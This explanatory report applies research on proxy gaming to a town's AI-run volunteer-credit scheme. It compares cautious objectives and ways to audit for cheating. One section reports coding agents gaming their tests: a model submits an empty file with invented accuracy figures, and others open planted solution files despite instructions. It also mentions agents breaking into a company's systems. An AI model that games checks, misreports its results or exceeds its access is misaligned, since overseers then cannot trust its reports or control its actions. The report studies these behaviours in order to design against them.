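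Votes give the people affected a say in the objective, but the simulated players are a weak point. Tacchetti and colleagues warn in a 2025 review, cited by Rawat, that models built by imitating people aren't robust against people who expect to be modelled and act strategically. The players in the original games had no planner to outwit, so programs that copy them won't try to outwit one.

### Language models that share out work

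A council might skip the special training and ask a general-purpose language model to allocate its shifts. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 language models in a similar role. Each distributed questions and mathematics problems among 12 smaller AI models over about 100 rounds, in 63 cases. The researchers treated each task as a job opportunity, so they measured a recipient's welfare by the number of tasks it received.

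The researchers measured efficiency as correct answers per unit of cost, where longer answers cost more, and fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the task counts. They multiplied the two to get the overall score. For comparison, they ran simple rules without a language model. A fairness-first rule gave each task to whoever had received the fewest so far, and an efficiency-first rule chose among the recipients with the best returns.

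| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-first rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency-first rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best language model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest score) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

The scores differ slightly from the product of the two columns, presumably because each score is an average over the 63 cases. Both simple rules beat all 20 language models, and random choice beat 15 of them. Models that people rate highly in conversation often did badly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place in a popular chat ranking, but came 13th and 19th here.

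Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a utilitarian leaning and sacrifice fairness to efficiency, but the table only partly supports this. The models were much less fair than random choice, yet even the most efficient of them scored only 69.46 for efficiency, little more than half the efficiency-first rule's score. One cause of both results seems to be that the recipients started with reputation labels, and several highly rated models kept trusting these labels when the results contradicted them. A planner with the same habit would keep overlooking people like the street cleaners in Longshan. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because they saw only the last three rounds of history while the fairness-first rule used a running count.

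The wording of the instructions also changed the allocations. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. When they threatened Claude Sonnet 4 with penalties for inequality, its fairness rose by 0.23 and its efficiency fell by about 18. Across ten models, threats raised fairness by 0.08 on average. Two councils using the same model could therefore unintentionally run noticeably different welfare policies because their staff phrased the instructions differently. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may score differently.

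### Agents that go after the answer

Coding offers better evidence on whether an AI will exploit the measure itself. Developers usually score a coding agent by running automated tests on its work. The agent can pass by solving the problem, but sometimes also by finding the answers or fooling the tests.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. Every task had an honest solution. The share of runs in which a model took an illegitimate shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the code that would check its submission and found that the code never opened the program. It then submitted an empty file in place of the program, along with invented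 accuracy figures.

A model's training seems to affect how often it takes shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same underlying model as R1-Zero but learned mainly from examples instead of rewards, took shortcuts in only 0.6% of runs. Thaman notes that the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, no model took shortcuts less often, and most took them clearly more often. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the rates for the two Claude models with perfect records rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. Those last two increases are small enough that they could be chance, but the pattern across all 13 models is unlikely to be. Rates also jumped at the fifth step of a task, the first one that the agent couldn't check for itself.

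Closing the shortcuts worked, which is the most useful result for a designer. When Thaman restricted access to files, tightened the checks and verified each step, the average rate at which models took shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks they solved hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after).

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested newer models. They planted a folder containing the solution and the tests in each of 89 coding tasks and logged every time an agent opened those files. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks. That figure is hard to interpret because a note in the folder described the files but didn't forbid reading them. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions cut the rate to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solutions or tests cut it to zero.

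Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general warning (59.8% of tasks) than without it (47.7%), and still opened them in 16.3% of tasks when the researchers told it not to read the folder. Given the same instruction, GLM-5.2 ran the files in one task, then reasoned that this might be allowed because the instruction mentioned only reading.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested models on 20 hard problems from large software projects. Gui removed the answers by cutting off the internet and deleting the later versions of the code that contained the fixes. Nearly every model still searched for the answer on some problems, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments where the answers were available. The count probably includes some innocent behaviour, because Gui's broadest category covers listing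 installed software, which engineers also do for ordinary reasons.

In Roth and colleagues' runs, by contrast, half of the agents that opened the forbidden files did so in the first quarter of the run. The set-up may explain the difference, since an agent that looks around before starting work could easily come across a folder of solutions.

### Why the rates don't combine

These studies can't establish a single rate at which AI agents game their scores. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, in which an agent can pass only by violating its instructions, and on EvilGenie, which looks for cheating on programming problems.

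| Test | What counts as gaming | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Taking any of six kinds of shortcut when an honest solution exists | 0% to 13.9% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, with a general warning | Opening a planted file | 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 59.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | 78% to 100% |
| EvilGenie | Cheating on programming problems | At most 2% |

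Suppose a model games 90% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench and 2% on EvilGenie. With equal numbers of tasks, the average is 46%, which is far from its rate on either test. Someone who wanted a lower figure could get about 11% by using nine EvilGenie tasks for every ImpossibleBench task. The ranking of the models also depends on the test. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but gamed ImpossibleBench least.

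The rates are also lower limits of different kinds. Roth and colleagues can detect only the cheating they planted, and Thaman's rules may miss new forms of cheating. Gui counts attempts, none of which could have succeeded.

Gaming can make a measure almost impossible to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. More runs wouldn't narrow the range much, because the disagreement is over what to count as success. The council would also have to decide what to count if it learned that many credits were false but not which ones.

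AI systems can also cause damage outside their tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What carries over to a town

The tax simulations give a council good reason to expect that residents will search its rules for easy ways to gain, including ways the designer never listed. They also support training a planner on people who adapt. But the 16% gain is a poor guide to what a civic planner could achieve. The simulation has every worker's true income and utility, so its planner maximises almost exactly what its designers care about, whereas the town's planner would have only credits. The AI Economist tests whether an AI can find good rules when given an accurate measure, so it doesn't show how badly an AI would do with a flawed one.

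The coding studies deal with that second situation, but in a very different setting. A planner that can only propose a table of credit rates lacks the opportunity to cheat that a coding agent has when it can reach the tests. It gains much the same opportunity if the council also lets it write to the ledger, choose which clubs may certify hours or edit the report on its own performance. Thaman's results suggest removing that access before relying on instructions. They also suggest that gaming becomes more likely when a target is hard to meet honestly, for example if the council tells the planner to raise volunteering by a fifth in January.

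The percentages don't carry over to civic-contribution scores. A coding agent's shortcut usually leaves a trace in a log, and a program can be tested to see whether it works. A council would have neither check on a planner that favours generous clubs.

### A test with everyone rewarded for gaming

The council can look for problems before launch by building a simulated town and rewarding everybody in it for gaming the scheme. The testers first write down how much good each act does there, including care that nobody logs. They hide these values from the planner, which sees only the ledger and has the same objective and access as it would in the real town.

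Simulated residents earn money from credits and lose something for each hour of effort. They can volunteer, give up caring for a neighbour, invent hours or sign for one another. Simulated secretaries earn praise or funding for the hours they certify. They can approve claims without checking them or leave out the work of people they don't know. These programs need to learn for themselves which actions are rewarded, because records from before the scheme would contain little faking for them to copy.

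Suppose the planner has 100,000 volunteer hours to place. A strict secretary certifies one credit for each hour placed, and that hour produces an hour of help. A lenient secretary certifies 1.5 credits for each hour, but nobody minds when volunteers leave early, so the hour produces only 0.7 hours of help.

| Round | What changes | Credits | Hours of real help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All secretaries are strict | 100,000 | 100,000 |
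| 2 | Half of them become lenient | 125,000 | 85,000 |
| 3 | The planner sends everyone to the lenient clubs | 150,000 | 70,000 |

A test with honest secretaries would end after the first round, and the planner would pass. If the secretaries were dishonest but the allocation of shifts was fixed, the test would end after the second round. The testers have to let both sides adapt to find that the planner's response loses another 15,000 hours, as many as the leniency did. In a fourth round, the strict secretaries would probably become lenient too, because they now have no volunteers. The totals would stay the same, but the planner would have no strict clubs left to send volunteers back to.

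Nobody knows how much care an hour of volunteering displaces, so the testers should run the simulation with several assumptions, such as none, half an hour and a full hour. The planner should do better than the existing points table in every version that the council considers realistic, not just on average, because the real town will match only one of them.

Real people should also take part. Zheng and colleagues paid players an average of $11.26 for about half an hour, so a council could afford to hire a few dozen residents and pay them for every credit they obtain dishonestly in a mock version of the scheme. Some should be club secretaries, who know how people actually fill in the forms.

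A rare failure takes many runs to find. If the planner picks a harmful rule in 1% of its decisions, a test of 300 independent decisions has a 5% chance of including no harmful choices. If that planner reset the credit rates every week, it would have about a 41% chance of picking at least one harmful rule in a year. The test also has to resemble the real job. Some of the models that Gui studied identified their environment as a test and kept cheating, but another model might behave well only when it detects a test.

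When the test exposes a loophole, the council will naturally close it and run the test again. After enough repeats, the planner will pass because the council has closed every loophole these simulated residents can exploit. Passing may be weak evidence that the planner can withstand other exploits. In Roth and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the planted files when the instructions described them, but it opened them in 15.9% of tasks when the warning was general. The council should therefore keep back some of its simulated towns and paid cheats, and use them only once, on the version it intends to launch.

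## Choosing an objective for the AI that allows for a flawed score

Tests on a simulated town can expose a bad plan, but the council still has to tell the planner what to aim for. Researchers have proposed several objectives that use a score more cautiously than the obvious instruction, which is to collect as many credits as possible. All of these objectives need information that the score can't provide.

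### One budget, five plans

Suppose the council has 100,000 to spend on recruiting volunteers, and its staff have written five plans. Volunteers are scarce, so a plan that draws people into one activity takes some of them from others. For each plan, the staff forecast how many extra credits it would bring, what share of housebound residents would get a visit within a week of asking, and what share of food parcels would arrive on time.

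| Plan | Extra credits | Visits within a week | Parcels on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend litter picks | 50,000 | 30% | 60% |
| Stewards for sports clubs | 45,000 | 55% | 50% |
| Drivers for the food bank | 35,000 | 45% | 90% |
| Mix of drivers and visitors | 30,000 | 65% | 65% |
| Training for visitors | 20,000 | 90% | 60% |

A planner that maximises credits chooses the litter picks, and 70% of the residents who ask for a visit wait more than a week.

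### Minimums that the planner can't trade away

The council can rule out any plan that lets a service fall below a set level, then have the planner maximise credits among the rest. If it requires at least 50% for both visits and parcels, the planner chooses the stewards. If it requires 60%, the planner chooses the mix. At 70% no plan qualifies, so the council also needs a fallback, such as last year's budget.

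A hard minimum limits the damage from loopholes, because no number of credits can make up for missing it. But the objective doesn't reward exceeding the minimum, so the planner will often choose a plan that only just qualifies. The stewards plan delivers exactly 50% of parcels on time, so a small forecasting error would put it below the minimum. The council should set the minimum somewhat above the level residents need.

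A very strict version holds everything outside the score at its present level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an AI does this, and the score correctly values the attributes it includes, every gain in the score is an equal gain in welfare. In their four-attribute model, as applied to the town earlier, volunteering and blood donation start at 1 while care and friendship start at 7. The town has no spare resources, so a planner that must keep care and friendship at 7 can do nothing, and welfare stays at 16. If care and friendship may fall to 5, the planner reaches the best possible welfare, 20. If they may fall to 3, it reduces them too much and welfare ends at 18.81.

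Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. A minimum for care, for instance, requires somebody to measure care. Marklund and colleagues add that a designer can usually patch a failure she has identified, but can't list every possible failure in advance. An entitlement floor is the most useful minimum because it protects meals and housing even from plans that nobody foresaw.

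### The worst measure instead of the sum

The council could also tell the planner to maximise the lowest of several measures. The measures need a common scale, so suppose the council expresses credits as a percentage of 50,000.

| Plan | Credits | Visits | Parcels | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend litter picks | 100 | 30 | 60 | 63 | 30 |
| Stewards for sports clubs | 90 | 55 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
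| Drivers for the food bank | 70 | 45 | 90 | 68 | 45 |
| Mix of drivers and visitors | 60 | 65 | 65 | 63 | 60 |
| Training for visitors | 40 | 90 | 60 | 63 | 40 |

A planner that maximises the average of the measures (or their sum, which gives the same ranking) chooses the drivers, whereas one that maximises the lowest measure chooses the mix.

Now suppose the clubs running the litter picks inflate their credits to 100,000. That plan's average jumps to 97, the highest of the five, but its lowest measure is still 30. To game the worst-case objective, somebody has to raise whichever measure is lowest, which here means persuading housebound residents to report visits that never happened.

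The choice of scale still acts as a set of weights. If the council expresses credits as a percentage of a 100,000 target, credits become the lowest measure for most of the plans and the stewards win. Adding measures also adds noise. If ten measures have the same true value and independent errors, the lowest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too low, so the planner may spend the budget on a problem that is only random error in the data.

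Several measures can also omit the same thing. None of the three here includes unlogged care, so the lowest of them doesn't either. Developers of language models face a similar problem when they combine several reward models. *OPERA* (2026), a study of AI agents that run optical experiments, notes in its review of earlier research that such combinations only partly prevent the harm from over-optimising.

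### Choosing at random among the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system that picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one. To illustrate the danger she had in mind, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an AI that tries to make money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash.

Taylor's system, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which describes the plans that trusted people might choose and how likely they are to choose each one. The system ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution and picks from that fraction without changing the relative odds. With *q* = 0.1, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before. This gives a bound on harm:

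expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a loophole that does 200 units of harm, and the others do none. People who choose from the base distribution cause 0.2 units of harm on average. A quantilizer causes an average of at most 2 units with *q* = 0.1 and at most 4 with *q* = 0.05. If the loophole plan has the highest score, a maximiser chooses it every time and causes 200 units.

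To set *q*, the council has to weigh this harm against the gain from better plans. The table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that each standard deviation is worth 10 units of welfare, apart from the hidden harm.

| *q* | Average gain | Greatest expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the base distribution) | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 2 | 15.5 |
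| 0.05 | 20.6 | 4 | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 26.7 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 33.7 | 200 | −166.3 |

Taylor proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score of all rules with the same limit on how much they can raise any plan's probability, as the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains.

If the staff would choose each of the five plans for the volunteer budget equally often and *q* is 0.4, the planner chooses either the litter picks or the stewards, with equal probability.

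| Objective | Choice |
|---|---|
| Most credits | Litter picks |
| Most credits, with both services at 50% or more | Stewards |
| Highest average of the three measures | Drivers |
| Highest worst measure | Mix |
| Random choice from the top 40% by credits | Litter picks or stewards |

The quantilizer serves the housebound residents poorly. It protects people from rare plans with extreme scores, but the litter picks are an ordinary plan that the staff might well have chosen themselves. If plans that earn high credits usually leave visiting services poor, the council needs a better score.

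Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on what the score omits. Suppose half the plans do 10 units of unrecorded good and the other half do 10 units of unrecorded harm, so the base distribution breaks even. If the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 picks only from that half and loses 10 units on average. The bound on harm still holds, but the town loses the unrecorded good. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

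Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations for each. In one task, the designer wants a robot to hop forward but rewards it for leaning forward, and a maximiser leans until it falls over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks, but one clearly beat simple imitation of the demonstrations only on the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

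The bound also weakens as the planner makes more choices. If it makes three separate weekly choices with *q* = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three can become 1,000 times as likely as before. The council should therefore have the planner choose among plans for a whole year.

A commenter on *when to use quantilization* compares quantilization to paying teachers for reaching a pass mark in test scores instead of for every extra point. The reply is that all the teachers may exploit the test as far as they can, and then nothing limits the false performance. The council's list of plans has the same weakness if clubs write their plans knowing that the planner will rank them by credits, so the council should use plans from before the scheme where it can.

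Randomness alone gives little protection against a flawed score. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests in which researchers turned a set of simple safety games into text and trained language models on the visible reward. Training widened the gap between that reward and a hidden safety objective, and encouraging the models to act more randomly (entropy regularisation) didn't solve the problem. Taylor's proposal relies instead on choosing among plans that trusted people might have chosen anyway.

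### Staying close to a trusted policy

A quantilizer discards every plan outside its top fraction. The council could instead let the planner consider any plan but subtract a penalty from each plan's score for departing from a trusted base policy, such as what the staff do now. Developers already train chatbots this way.

Laidlaw and colleagues count a score as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the aim across the situations that arise under the base policy. They say that reward hacking has occurred if optimising such a score leaves people worse off than the base policy did. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars receive a reward for raising average speed, which normally goes with shorter journeys. The cars learn to block the slip roads onto a motorway, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while drivers on the slip roads wait indefinitely.

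Their main theorem gives a guarantee. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, and *r* the correlation between score and aim,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (score gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the planner has moved from the situations the base policy produces. If *r* = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the score rises by 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same rise requires χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the council has no assurance of any gain.

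The choice of distance matters because the usual one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows slowly when an AI does something rare. If the staff send 10% of shifts to lenient clubs and the planner sends all of them there, the KL divergence is 2.3 and the χ² divergence is 9. If the staff had sent only 0.1% there, the KL divergence would be 6.9 but the χ² divergence would be 999. A χ² penalty therefore discourages a planner far more from relying on a loophole that the staff almost never used.

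It also matters whether the penalty compares actions or the situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an AI saves money by giving slightly less insulin each time. Its actions stay close to the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a planner that cut the number of visitors by 2% a week would look normal every week, but only 35% of the visitors would remain after a year.

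Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in four realistic simulations. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Objective | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Score with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
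| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward (impossible in practice) | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

For the chatbot, comparing actions and comparing situations are equivalent, so only the change from KL to χ² matters. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement on the base policy. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, presumably because the best policy was far from the base policy.

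These figures also slightly overstate the method's performance, because they come from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A council couldn't find that strength without measuring welfare, although the χ² penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

A score can also look better in training than it is. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward that mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature. In its simple example, the reward seems to predict what people will accept, but training a language model on it in the standard way lowers the share of acceptable answers. The council would make the same mistake if it estimated *r* from records that club secretaries had padded.

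### Stopping before the score reaches its maximum

Instead of penalising distance, the council can tell the planner when to stop. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the score and the aim as directions with an angle between them, much as Braganza does. The council supplies an upper limit on this angle, *θ*. The planner improves the score step by step and stops when

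score gained ÷ distance moved < sin *θ* × *m*,

where *m* is the most score that a unit of movement could gain if nothing stood in the way. Beyond this point, at least one aim within *θ* of the score is getting worse.

In the town with four attributes, the score counts only volunteering and blood donation, while the aim counts all four equally, so the true angle between them is 45 degrees. As volunteering and blood donation rise, the planner must give up more care and friendship for each further gain. The table shows where the planner stops for different values of *θ*.

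| Angle the council assumes | Volunteering and blood donation (each) | Care and friendship (each) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |
| 30° | 6.12 | 3.54 | 19.32 |
| 45° | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 60° | 3.54 | 6.12 | 19.32 |
| 90° | 1 | 7 | 16 |

With the right angle, the planner stops exactly at the peak. An error of 15 degrees in either direction lowers the result by only about 3%, but a council that assumes the score is perfect gets the worst result.

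Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds. Without it, optimising the score eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type and size of the world. In the other four fifths of cases, any reward lost by using the rule was lost for no benefit, because there was no fall to prevent. If the council underestimates the angle, the rule can in the worst case do as much damage as maximising the score.

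The angle *θ* gives another worst-case objective, in which the planner can choose the policy that does best under the least favourable aim within *θ* of the score. Karwowski and colleagues show that this amounts to crediting the policy for what it does in the score's direction and subtracting tan *θ* times what it does in other directions. At 45 degrees the planner subtracts exactly what the policy does in other directions, and at 60 degrees it subtracts 1.73 times as much.

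A council could estimate the angle by asking experts to judge the welfare effects of a sample of policies and comparing their judgements with the scores. This might be too expensive to do often, but the council needs only a cautious upper limit on the angle.

### Treating the score as evidence about welfare

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that an AI should treat the objective its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted. Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that the designers chose an objective that works well in the situations they had in mind. The AI then works out which aims could have led them to write it.

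Suppose the council decided on one credit per hour when every club was short of helpers. It may have believed that any hour of volunteering does good, or that an hour does good only where help is short. The rule fits both beliefs equally well, so the planner gives each a probability of one half. It can fill ordinary shifts, which are worth 15 under either belief, or shifts at a new depot with plenty of helpers. The depot shifts are worth 20 if any hour does good, and −10 if they only take volunteers away from neighbours who need them. Their expected value is 5, so the planner fills the ordinary shifts.

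The planner would do even better by asking an official. It would get 20 half the time and 15 otherwise, which averages 17.5, or 16.5 after subtracting 1 unit for the time the answer takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already described this kind of relationship in 2016, and researchers now call it an assistance game. The person and the AI both aim to satisfy the person's wishes, but only the person knows what those wishes are, so the AI has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

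This approach protects residents when the planner meets a situation the council never considered. However, it takes up officials' time, and the planner misses some good opportunities because it is unsure. The approach fails if the true aim isn't among those the planner considers. For example, if neither aim includes the value of a resident's unlogged care, the planner won't ask about it. The planner will also ask fewer questions as it becomes more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced.

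People's answers and behaviour can also mislead the AI. A secretary who wants more volunteers has a reason to report that the depot is short of help even if it isn't. Cross and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour alone can't reveal the preferences of people who don't always act rationally. A resident who never asks for a visit may want to be left alone or may be too embarrassed to ask. An assistance game with one person also leaves out the question of whose wishes count, which a council with 50,000 adults has to answer.

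### Revising the objective as the town changes

The council can also replace the objective after seeing what the planner does with it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this as a series of reviews in which a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the AI an objective, which may be new, or switches the AI off.

If the AI might do anything that raises the score, it could destroy a huge amount of care to raise volunteering slightly before the next review. The best outcome the person can guarantee is then to gain nothing, by switching the AI off at once.

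Revising the objective works if the AI puts any resources it frees into raising the score, changes the world only slightly between reviews, and doesn't interfere when the person changes the objective. At each review, the person bases the score on the attributes that welfare is most sensitive to at the time.

Suppose the planner raises volunteering and blood donation by one unit each a month, starting from 1. After four months both are at 5 and welfare is at its peak. A council that reviews the objective monthly can stop the planner there. If the council waits six months, welfare will have fallen back to 16, and after a year the town will have no care or friendship left.

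Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine revision with a ban on changing anything outside the current objective. At each review, the person scores only the attribute most worth raising and the one least worth raising. The planner could first trade care for volunteering until both reach 5, then friendship for blood donation. They prove that this procedure reaches the best possible state but acknowledge that both parts are hard to put into practice.

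Revision also gives people a new way to influence the scheme. Clubs can lobby for higher credit rates before a review, and officials can choose which figures the reviewers see. If the planner writes the report, it can protect an easy objective by leaving out bad news. Training on total credits over several years would favour such reports even if the planner had no intention of deceiving anyone.

The council can have someone else write the report. It can also score the planner only on the period before the next review, so that it gains nothing from influencing later objectives. Karwowski and colleagues found that over-optimising did less damage when their simulated agents gave less weight to the future. But a planner with a short horizon may also neglect slow work such as training visitors.

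### When the trusted policy is unjust

Cautious objectives tend to preserve what people already do, including unfair practices. Suppose one estate has 30% of the town's housebound residents, but the staff have always sent it only 5% of the visits. If the staff would choose a fair plan once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses it at most once in 100, even if that plan has the highest score. The quantilizer never chooses a plan that the staff would never choose.

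A penalty has a similar effect. Raising the estate's share from 5% to 30% gives a χ² of about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.8, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem would guarantee a benefit only if the score rose by more than about 0.69 standard deviations. The formula treats sending visitors to a neglected estate the same as sending them to a lenient club.

The bound on expected harm also applies to the total across the whole town, so an average of 2 units could mean a small inconvenience for everybody or a serious loss on one estate.

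The council would probably do better to correct the injustices it knows about with a minimum, such as visits in proportion to need, and keep the cautious rule for everything else. It could instead ask a panel that includes housebound residents to write a fairer base distribution, but nobody would have seen the panel's plans in operation, so their expected harm would be a guess.

### Choosing between the objectives

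The best objective for a council depends largely on what it can find out.

| Objective | What the council must know | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hard minimums | Which services to protect, and at what level | Good plans that narrowly miss a minimum |
| Highest worst measure | How to put the measures on one scale | Large gains in services that already do well |
| Random choice among the better plans | What trusted people would choose, and how much harm that does | The very best plans |
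| Penalty for departure | How closely the score tracks welfare under present practice | Reforms far from present practice |
| Early stopping | The largest plausible angle between score and aim | Any gains after the planner stops |
| Score as evidence | Which aims might lie behind the score | Time, and opportunities that look uncertain |
| Regular revision | How the unscored parts of welfare are doing | Speed, and staff time for reviews |

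The town could combine some of these for its volunteer budget. Requiring 50% for both services leaves the stewards, the mix and the training. The planner could then choose at random between the stewards and the mix, which have the most credits. Each would be 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as when the staff chose among all five, so expected harm could be at most 2.5 times as high.

With only five plans, though, councillors could read and debate them all, which would be easier to defend than a coin toss to a club that lost its funding. Random choice and penalties become more useful when an AI system generates thousands of plans that nobody has time to read.

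## Auditing the score and deciding when to change or stop it

Every objective in the previous section depends on figures that somebody has to keep checking while the scheme runs. The cheapest checks use records the council already has, while more expensive ones involve surveying residents or going back to see whether the work happened.

### Clusters just above a threshold

If 100 logged hours earn priority for an allotment, the council should count the residents who end the year just below and just above 100. Colombian officials and English ambulance services left telltale clusters of results on the favourable side of a cutoff. Suppose the neighbouring bands suggest that about 270 residents should have 90 to 99 hours and 240 should have 100 to 109, but the ledger shows 150 and 360. The offer of priority has apparently shifted about 120 residents from just below 100 hours to 100 or more.

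Some volunteers whose totals fall just above a threshold may be honest, since someone with 94 hours in December has a good reason to do two more shifts. Her extra hours will appear as new December shifts, which other volunteers will remember, while padding is more likely to appear as late additions to shifts from the spring. A scheme that pays for every credit has no threshold for totals to cluster around, so it needs other checks for gaming.

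### Credits that rise while nothing else improves

A held-out measure is an indicator of welfare that the council collects but never rewards, so nobody has a reason to game it. For example, the town could anonymously ask residents whether anyone helped them the last time they needed it. If credits rise by a fifth and the share who got help stays at 60%, the extra credits probably come from false claims, hours shifted from unlogged care to logged work, or work that helps nobody. The survey can't show which of these is happening, but none of them is worth rewarding.

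Air pollution data from China show how inaccurate official figures can be when nobody checks them independently. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied what happened when cities automated their pollution monitors. Cities switched on different days, and there was no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day a city switched. Across 654 comparisons around the switch, reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. According to an American Economic Association summary, the estimates were positive in more than 70% of cities but statistically significant in only 33 cities. Greenstone and colleagues also found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. Differences between old and new instruments might explain part of the jump, but probably not all of it.

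Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests the false figures had left people less protected than they wanted to be. A false ledger could do similar harm in the town, because a woman who believes a volunteer visits her father every Tuesday may stop going herself.

Automation only helps with what a machine can detect. A card reader at the food bank would stop a secretary from inventing shifts at her desk, but one volunteer could still swipe five friends' cards.

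### Spotting a recorder who cheats

The council can also compare the records that different club secretaries produce. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt made this kind of comparison among Chicago teachers to find those who had changed their pupils' answers on a multiple-choice test. They combined two signs. The first was a sharp rise in a class's scores followed by a very small rise or a fall the next year, because false gains don't last. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same unlikely answers in a row, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

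Either sign can occur by chance, and in most classrooms the two were almost unrelated. But among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, the share with a sharp rise and fall in test scores was much higher. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year.

Teachers also cheated more when poor results had worse consequences. From 1996, Chicago put schools with poor results on probation and began holding back pupils who failed. Cheating then rose in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classrooms, where pupils took different versions of the test, presumably because changing the answers took more work. A council could apply both findings by having secretaries certify the hours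 of one another's clubs.

To see what their method missed, Jacob and Levitt altered some answer sheets themselves. The method caught the change only 4% of the time when they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, and less than 60% of the time when they corrected six answers for half the class. It wrongly flagged good teachers who had honestly achieved the same improvement only 2% of the time. The method therefore catches blatant cheats but misses many moderate ones.

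In the town, the equivalent signs might be members who always log identical shifts, hours recorded for days when the food bank was closed, or a club whose credits halve when a new secretary takes over.

### Going back to check

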